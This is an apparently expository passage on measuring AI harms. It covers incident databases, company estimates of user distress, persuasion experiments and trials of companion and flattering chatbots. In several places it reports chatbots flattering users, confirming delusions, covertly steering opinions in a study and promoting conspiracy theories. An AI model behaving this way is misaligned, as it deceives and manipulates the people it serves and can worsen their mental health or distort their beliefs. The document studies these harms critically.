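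The entry treats causation as settled too. Its AI-generated summary says that chatbots "can worsen" symptoms, but the AI-generated explanation below it says that chatbot use has directly led to worse illness and even suicides, which is why the monitor labels the study an incident and not a hazard. The study drew on medical records, which can rarely show what would have happened to a patient without the chatbot. (The page carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.)

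A diffuse harm that nobody has studied may produce no entry. In the hypothetical example of 5,000 extra cases of depression a year, the monitor would probably list nothing until a researcher published the finding and a newspaper covered it, and then it would list one incident.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where a news-based database can be checked against a better record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and penalizes companies that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these official reports with the AI Incident Database, which listed 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025.

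The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, although the paper's calculations use 85. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant, so a fixed reporting lag doesn't explain the mismatch.

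Abraham and colleagues also tried to place each month in one of six phases, an idea borrowed from epidemic monitoring. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "endemic", meaning a steady level of incidents, and finally to "rare and mitigated". They applied the same rules to both records and got the same phase in 13 of the 85 months (15.3%). Chance alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, which means there was almost no agreement beyond chance.

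Part of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, but California was never in that phase because it had at least one collision every month. Even in the other 39 months, the phases matched only 13 times. The database included a few crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, while the official record includes collisions too minor to make the news. The two records therefore cover somewhat different events, but most areas of AI have only the news-based kind.

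Reporting was also slow, with a mean delay of 170 days. The fitted delay model implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports probably pulled up the mean. Because some incidents have not yet been reported, the most recent months in such a database tend to look safer than they were.

### Dividing by miles driven

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage reports to convert the database's counts into rates for December 2020 to November 2024. Incidents per month stayed almost flat, but incidents per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 each month. This would suggest that the cars were getting safer, or at least that news outlets were reporting fewer incidents per mile driven.

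Someone who saw only the number of incidents would miss any such improvement, much as engineers missed the effect of cold on the O-rings when their chart left out the undamaged flights. But the evidence for a decline is weak, because if the rate had no real trend, random variation would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The paper concludes that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. Its data are consistent with that, but also with no change in the rate. The rate is newsworthy incidents divided by miles driven in California, so a change in what journalists found interesting could also affect it.

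Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can get more from a database than a statistical model can. They read the entries and picked out three turning points: Google's first reported crash in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They say two of these matched important changes in the official collision record. This is a plausible use of the database, but not a blind test, because they had already analysed the official record.

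Self-driving cars are about the easiest case for this kind of monitoring. A crash happens at a known time and place, only a few companies operate the cars, and the law requires them to report both collisions and miles driven. If a news-based database tracks crashes this badly, there is little reason to expect it to track the mental health of chatbot users well.

### Deepfakes and a doubtful denominator

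Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings, often of real people. No government counts how many are made or how many do harm. Abraham and colleagues applied similar methods to 296 deepfake incidents in the database from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022, then rose sharply in 2023.

The paper adjusted these counts for public attention, measured by Google searches for the word "deepfake", and for how widely available the tools were. The adjusted level of incidents rose in March 2022, a year before the raw count did, and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The paper concludes that deepfake incidents have become endemic.

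That result depends on a weak proxy for exposure. The researchers counted the stars, or public bookmarks, that people had given to eight projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools falling out of use. But a star doesn't show whether someone ran the program or how many fakes they made with it, and commercial apps may not appear on GitHub. If the number of stars doubled while people made ten times as many deepfakes, the method would show a fivefold rise in harm per use even if the true rate had not changed.

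Abraham and colleagues check their result by making the stars lose weight faster, with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and by varying other settings. The shift from low to high appears in every check, but none of the checks tests whether stars track the number of deepfakes. The researchers acknowledge that their phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the true risk. They also link the March 2022 change to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, though both came out in 2023, which fits the rise in the raw count better than the rise in the adjusted count.

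Even informal statements about deepfake numbers attract attention. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model. Four days later, a *Guardian* headline described the work as a study.

### Reports from users

Dai and colleagues want to collect evidence directly from the people who use AI or are affected by it. Anyone who thought a particular system had harmed them could file a report. An administrator would pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. The administrator might be the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

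One model for the proposal is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States. Health officials investigate when an illness is reported more often than its base rate would predict, as happened with inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination. For AI, Dai and colleagues describe a hospital that collects complaints about software that writes up doctors' appointments. The reports might show that the software tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, while a single doctor might put one such mistake down to bad luck.

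Informal complaints are useful but not enough. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, after people posted examples online. But this fault affected almost everybody and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000, or that is dull to read about, is much less likely to get attention online. A company reporting channel would be better, but Wei and Heim found that some AI developers have none for harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred.

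User reports would work best for harms that people notice and connect to the AI. Someone whose opinion has drifted over six months may not notice the change, and someone with a delusion may think only the chatbot is telling the truth. Relatives could report some of these cases, as they did to the Human Line Project. A reporting scheme would still need usage data, a company's own records of how people use its system, to tell whether 500 complaints came from a user base of a thousand or a hundred million.

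### Searching social media

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then summarised these posts and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

Researchers checked 100 of the first filter's decisions and agreed with 35 of the 50 acceptances and 49 of the 50 rejections. If those rates held throughout, about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts were not about AI harm, and the filter missed roughly 100,000 that were. The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single post. Rowe and colleagues set the filter to accept doubtful posts and relied on later sorting to remove some of the irrelevant ones.

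The most common category, user frustration, applied to 45% of the posts. Psychological distress applied to 14%. This category included grief over a discontinued AI companion, a harm that Rowe and colleagues could not find in any expert list they reviewed. About 8,500 posts described this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good.

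These peaks appeared within days of the changes, much sooner than an academic study could have found them, though the researchers only identified them afterwards. The cause is also easy to see because the users named it. But this kind of grief begins almost immediately, and the person suffering it knows exactly what they have lost, so it is more like a sore arm after a vaccination than the heart attacks from rofecoxib.

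The collection can't show how common any of these harms is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers chose the 1,000 communities because they contained a high share of posts about AI harm. A rising number of posts may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more of them are talking about it. Dai and colleagues describe a similar limit in research on one ChatGPT forum, where the number of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and companionship seemed to grow after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Without usage data, nobody could say how many people were using it this way or whether the new model was the reason.

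### OpenAI's estimates of distress

AI companies have that usage data but seldom publish it. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that model providers collect some information about how their systems affect people but generally do not share it, even in aggregate. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released some of the most detailed figures available.

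OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, the figure used to calculate the third column.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
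|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

Adding the rows would overstate the total, because some people showed more than one of these signs. Multiplying a row by 52 would not give a yearly figure either, because the same people may appear in more than one week. The 560,000 could be mostly the same people every week, a small group with long-lasting problems, or mostly new people, which would add up to many millions over a year.

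OpenAI classified the conversations using detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what each kind of distress looks like in a chat. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. A psychiatrist diagnosing psychosis would examine the patient, ask about drugs and sleep, and often talk to the family, but OpenAI had only the messages. It could therefore mistake a novelist writing a paranoid character for someone who was ill, and it would miss a seriously ill person who used ChatGPT only for recipes.

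OpenAI also warned that it had to accept some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, but it did not say how many false positives there were. As with the imagined detector of future attackers, false alarms could outnumber real cases even at a tiny error rate. Wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, which would account for most of the 560,000 people in the first row. The company called the figures its best current estimates and said that later ones might not be comparable because its methods would change.

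Even an accurate count of distressed users would not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. As OpenAI points out, mental illness exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill. Some of them turn to a chatbot because they are ill, as in the cases of early psychosis that doctors have described. ChatGPT could have made a person worse, helped them or had no effect, and their first message about suicide might look the same in each case. The count could even rise for a good reason, if people who had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts began telling a chatbot that directed them to help.

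Emotional attachment differs slightly because the attachment is to ChatGPT itself, so the product must have contributed to it. It is still unclear whether the attachment harmed the person. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be neglecting their friends, or may have had no friends before they started using it.

OpenAI's figures are better evidence about how its product behaves. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. This is useful if the guidelines are right, but OpenAI did not report whether fewer people were hospitalised.

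Some of OpenAI's other figures came from tests and are easily confused with rates in ordinary use. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI had admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines and similar resources 9% of the time. The number appears to come from more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the new model's responses met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and said that the error rates did not represent average use.

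### Later figures on teenagers

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenage users. It included the average of under 15 minutes a day that OpenAI has cited in response to lawsuits, along with other figures on time spent. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), less than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. The significance of that figure depends heavily on whether it counts teenagers who do so on a typical day or those who have ever done so. These figures measure use, so they do not update the 2025 estimates of distress.

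凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story drawing on Reuters, reports that almost half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working. But some of them would have stopped in that time anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group and comparing the share who stopped.

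Outside testers got worse results for another protection, the alerts that ChatGPT is meant to send to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the charity Common Sense Media, tested these alerts in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests might have ended by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

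The test has an advantage over OpenAI's own figures because the testers knew which accounts should have triggered an alert and could count the misses. It does not give a miss rate for OpenAI's estimates of distress, since the company may use a different system for those. But planting known cases would be an easy way to check those estimates.

### Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs and choices

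Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked at what the chatbot did as well as how the user seemed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might lead someone astray:

- The user might come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude agreed that the government was plotting against them. The researchers call this reality distortion.
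- The user might let Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether they are a good person.
- The user might hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude had written word for word.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers saw mainly statistics and summaries. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three problems in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

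The researchers compared the ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" that should have been "severe" as agreement. The headline results are about severe cases, so errors between those two levels could change them a lot. The first model also filtered out a little over 10% of the conversations that should have gone through, which would make the rates slightly too low.

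Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The other two problems were rarer at the severe level but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

"Potential" here means that the conversation could have misled the user, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that something had actually gone wrong, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted.

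| Finding | Share of conversations | Number a day, if there are 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actions the user's own values would not support | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The researchers chose 100 million as a round number to illustrate the scale of chatbot use. The last column assumes that every chatbot behaves like Claude and has similar users, which is doubtful. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for those about health. An app used mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

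Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual distortion are probably lower limits, because people who act on bad advice often do not come back to tell the chatbot. This is reasonable, but other errors could make the rates too high. The model might classify a joke as a delusion, or a user might say they had sent a message when they had not.

The evidence on whether Claude caused users' distorted beliefs is mixed. Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with users than by making things up, and users most often sought out the distortion and built on it. Many of them may therefore have held the belief before the conversation began. Claude's agreement could have made them surer of it, as ChatGPT's replies probably did for Ms. A, but it is impossible to tell from a transcript what they would have believed a month later without that agreement.

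Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow a person over time. To learn whether users whose delusions Claude confirmed were more likely to end up in hospital, researchers would need outcome linkage, which means joining records of AI use to the same people's later records of health, crime or opinion. They would also need a comparison group of people with similar beliefs who did not use a chatbot, or whose chatbot had disagreed with them.

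The study's 0.076% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, because OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms in a week and Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude did something wrong. If every Claude user had ten conversations a week and the severe ones were spread at random, about 0.76% of users would have a severe conversation each week. If a few users accounted for most of the severe conversations, the share would be far smaller.

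Anthropic also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new versions of Claude. The researchers could not say why, since the people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on ratings to find harm would therefore tend to count them as successes, which is close to the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o.

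## Experiments on persuasion and emotional effects

Anthropic could not tell what its users would have believed if Claude had disagreed with them. Researchers can answer that kind of question for a group of people by running an experiment in which they randomly assign people to different chatbots or to none.

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 2,000 volunteers and give a chatbot only to those who get heads. The two groups will have roughly equal numbers of people who are lonely, sleep badly or follow politics closely, and of people with traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the chatbot caused the difference. For example, if 55% of the chatbot group and 50% of the other group support a tax, the chatbot raised support by about 5 points, though nobody can tell which supporters would have opposed the tax without it.

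Detecting rare harms requires very large experiments. To detect a rise in an illness from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow about 4.3 million people in each group for a year, and they would still have a one in five chance of missing it. Chatbot experiments usually have hundreds or thousands of participants.

Most of these experiments are also short. The British records suggested that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks only in people who took it for more than three months, so a four-week trial would probably have found nothing wrong.

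Effects can also pass from one person to another. A chatbot may persuade a man who then persuades his wife. If she is in the comparison group, the two groups will look more alike than they should. Researchers can partly avoid this by randomly assigning whole towns instead of individuals, but then they need many towns.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to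 politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead over them, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
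| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it still beat them.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

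False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false. User reports would therefore miss much of this kind of persuasion.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI's lead of 14.7p is well established (11.3p to 18.1p).

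### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more when they received a new £1 bonus.

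An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. The two results are consistent with an effect that fades gradually, although they involve different models and participants. Almost all of this evidence concerns one or a few conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

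### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use, since people rarely spend fifteen minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that worked normally until a particular economic policy came up, when it argued against the view the person had held at the start, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

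The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Its effect was about 11 times as large in standard deviations, which are the finer scale, so the 21-to-1 ratio in percentage points is only a rough comparison.

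The covert effect could easily be zero. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, more than twice the measured effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to confidently distinguish a 1-point effect from zero. The result is much better evidence that the covert effect was small than that it was exactly 1 point.

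Whether future chatbots could have a larger effect depends partly on why this one was so small. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. If the covert chatbot did little because the policy seldom came up, a chatbot that raised the subject itself might do more, but it might not if people had heard the arguments and were unmoved. Velez and colleagues emphasise the first step. They think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

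A chatbot with no instructions to persuade may have even less effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views when told to argue for a side, but had no measurable effect when answering normally. The result for normal answers was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them.

### What 1 point would mean across a country

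Suppose that an AI system really did shift opinion on a tax by 1 percentage point among 50 million people, all in the same direction:

$$0.01 \times 50{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

Half a million people would hold a different opinion because of AI, but no one could identify any of them, because people also change their minds for other reasons. Without AI, 2.5 million of the 50 million might have come to support the tax, and another 2.5 million might have turned against it. With AI, 3 million would come to support it. One in six of these new supporters would have changed their minds because of AI, but all 3 million could give reasons for their view. Some might even repeat a chatbot's argument that they would otherwise have read in a newspaper a week later.

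This total can't be estimated by multiplying the result from Velez and colleagues by 50 million, because their chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. Across a whole country, it would turn some supporters into opponents and some opponents into supporters, so overall support might barely move. A campaign would argue for the same position with everyone, but it could convert only the people who initially disagreed.

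Not every changed opinion is a harm. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who drops a mistaken view of a tax after reading accurate figures is better off. A chatbot that hides that it is campaigning is closer to manipulation, even if everything it writes is true.

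### Opinions, votes and rival campaigns

Changing someone's opinion on one policy may not change their vote. They may not vote, may care more about other issues, or may have returned to their old view by election day. If 60% of the 500,000 people voted, and one in ten of those voters switched candidates because of the tax, 30,000 votes would switch. In a two-candidate race, that would change the margin by 60,000, since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. A change of that size would seldom matter if it were spread across a large country, but it could decide the result in a closely divided state if the switches were concentrated there.

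Experiments during real campaigns come closer to measuring chatbots' effects on votes, but still don't measure them directly. Before the 2024 American election, researchers had voters talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *Smithsonian* magazine reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the participants were volunteers and that the researchers did not measure how anyone voted.

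*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can have sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite that work, note that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, so the approach that changes survey answers most may not be the one that gets people to act.

Comparisons with advertising can make AI's persuasive effects sound more powerful than they are, because campaign advertisements have little effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites an estimate that an advertisement changes vote choice by 0.7 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

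The effects of rival persuaders may also cancel out. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same voters, many people could change their minds without changing the vote totals. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could substantially raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on its instructions, and that a later correction could reverse the increase.

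The two sides' efforts would not fully cancel out if one side had more money or a better model, or reached people the other did not. Companies could also upset the balance by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, and telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them. A campaign that relies on falsehoods might therefore get less help from some chatbots than its opponents do.

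### After a close election

Suppose a candidate wins a state by 10,000 votes out of five million, and reporters then discover that the candidate's campaign used persuasive chatbots. Investigators could use records from the campaign and the AI company to find out what the chatbots wrote, how many voters read it and whether it was true.

Researchers can also check what ordinary chatbots told voters, if they start before polling day. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Each person asked twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off, and two AI models rated the answers for partisan slant. Comparing the two settings shows whether ChatGPT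 slants its answers based on a user's earlier conversations, but not whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

No one could count the votes that the campaign's chatbots had changed, because ballots are secret and the voters who chose to talk to the chatbots may already have been leaning toward the campaign's side. Polls would not settle the question either. Two polls would each need about 39,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift between them, and the economy, a scandal or a debate could still have caused that shift.

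The narrow margin makes attribution harder still. The result would have been reversed if just over 5,000 voters, about 0.1% of the total, had switched sides. Even if a good experiment found that such chatbots moved the vote by 0.5 points, with a plausible range from 0 to 1, we would not know whether they had decided this election. Several other things, including the weather, could each have moved 5,000 votes. Any that did would also be a but-for cause of the victory, so even proof that AI made the difference would not make it the main reason the candidate won.

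Better evidence would require planning. A campaign could withhold its chatbot from randomly chosen voting districts and compare their official results with those of the other districts. This would measure real votes, including those of people whose neighbours had persuaded them. But the campaign would have to give up some of the votes it hoped to win and would have little reason to publish the results.

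Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, we should expect to see it working, and that there is no evidence of it outside studies. The argument has some force against very large effects, which would tend to produce election results that polls and past voting could not explain. It is much weaker against a 1-point shift, which nobody would notice.

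### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the best-known early experiment on emotional effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They assigned 981 people to type or speak to ChatGPT over four weeks and to have different kinds of conversation with it, some of them personal. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

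The assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who used ChatGPT more did worse, but this is a correlation, because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random and let them choose how much to use ChatGPT.

Such a correlation can arise without any harm. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people are lonely before they start using a chatbot. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with a fifth of everyone else. That makes 260 heavy users, 100 of whom (38%) are lonely, and 740 light users, 100 of whom (14%) are lonely. Heavy users are nearly three times as likely as light users to be lonely, even though the chatbot has not affected anyone.

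Every group in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, so the trial compared ways of using it and could not show what happens to people who don't use it.

### Companions and going without AI

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that did include people without a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no detectable overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It is evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but it could have missed a smaller effect, or harm to a few people that was offset by benefits to others.

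Following people for longer usually means giving up random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Using the app for companionship predicted lower well-being. But only 37% completed the second survey, and the researchers' correction for the missing people depends on assumptions about why they left. People who were already withdrawing from their friends may also have been the ones who kept using the app for companionship.

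Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a randomized experiment on established users by having them stop using AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

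People who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. A difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if giving up AI had no effect. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person and having more support from others. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as recipes. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably change, which Zhao and colleagues say is consistent with earlier studies over similar periods.

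The loneliness result is plausible but uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to be good for them may have answered accordingly. Only 74% of the one-day group finished the main study, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Reweighting the data to allow for this gave similar estimates, but no method can fully recover the answers of people who left. About a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group broke the rules or admitted using AI, so the measured effect is probably smaller than the effect of giving it up completely.

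Two weeks after the trial ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also reported using AI less than the other group, so the difference may be a continuing effect of lower use. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference. If the pattern with account age holds up, trials that introduce new users to a chatbot for a few weeks will underestimate the effects of years of use.

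The trial also suggests how an emotional effect could spread beyond the user. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning their mother, she gets one fewer call. A trial that surveys only chatbot users will miss the effect on her.

### Experiments on flattery

Flattery is easier to test than companionship, because researchers can make two versions of a chatbot that differ mainly in how readily they agree. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published in *Science*, participants got advice about conflicts with other people from either an AI that endorsed their behaviour or a less flattering one. The flattering AI made them less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, but they trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. That fits OpenAI's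 user tests, in which the flattering version of GPT-4o did better.

The flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often. This may explain the reduced willingness to make up, though the researchers examined it only in an exploratory analysis. The experiments establish that flattery can change what people intend to do, but not whether they actually stayed on bad terms or for how long. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhao and colleagues cite, report that flattering AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

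None of these experiments can settle whether flattery makes people psychotic, because too few participants would fall ill during trials of this size, and recruiting people at high risk would be unethical.

Sohn, Ha and colleagues combined 38 randomised trials with 7,401 people and found that chatbots designed to treat mental illness reduced symptoms of depression by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (0.17 to 0.46), with a similar but less certain benefit for anxiety. These products differ from a general chatbot that someone talks to all night, and an average benefit can coexist with rare, serious harm. If about half of the participants used a chatbot and none of them came to serious harm, that would rule out only risks above about 1 in 1,200. Among 500 million users, a risk of that size would mean serious harm to about 400,000 people.

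## Measuring how much AI helps attackers

Researchers can ask volunteers to discuss a tax with a chatbot, but they cannot ask them to attack a hospital. To find out how much AI helps attackers, they set a safe task that resembles part of an attack and compare people who have AI with people who do not. They are trying to measure uplift, which for a single attacker is

$$\text{uplift} = Y_{\text{AI}} - Y_{\text{no AI}}$$

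Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved with search engines, forums, ordinary hacking tools and knowledgeable friends. When a real attacker has used AI, investigators can observe only the first and have to estimate the second, the counterfactual. The difference can be negative, since a chatbot can give bad advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore objects to the word "uplift", which implies an improvement.

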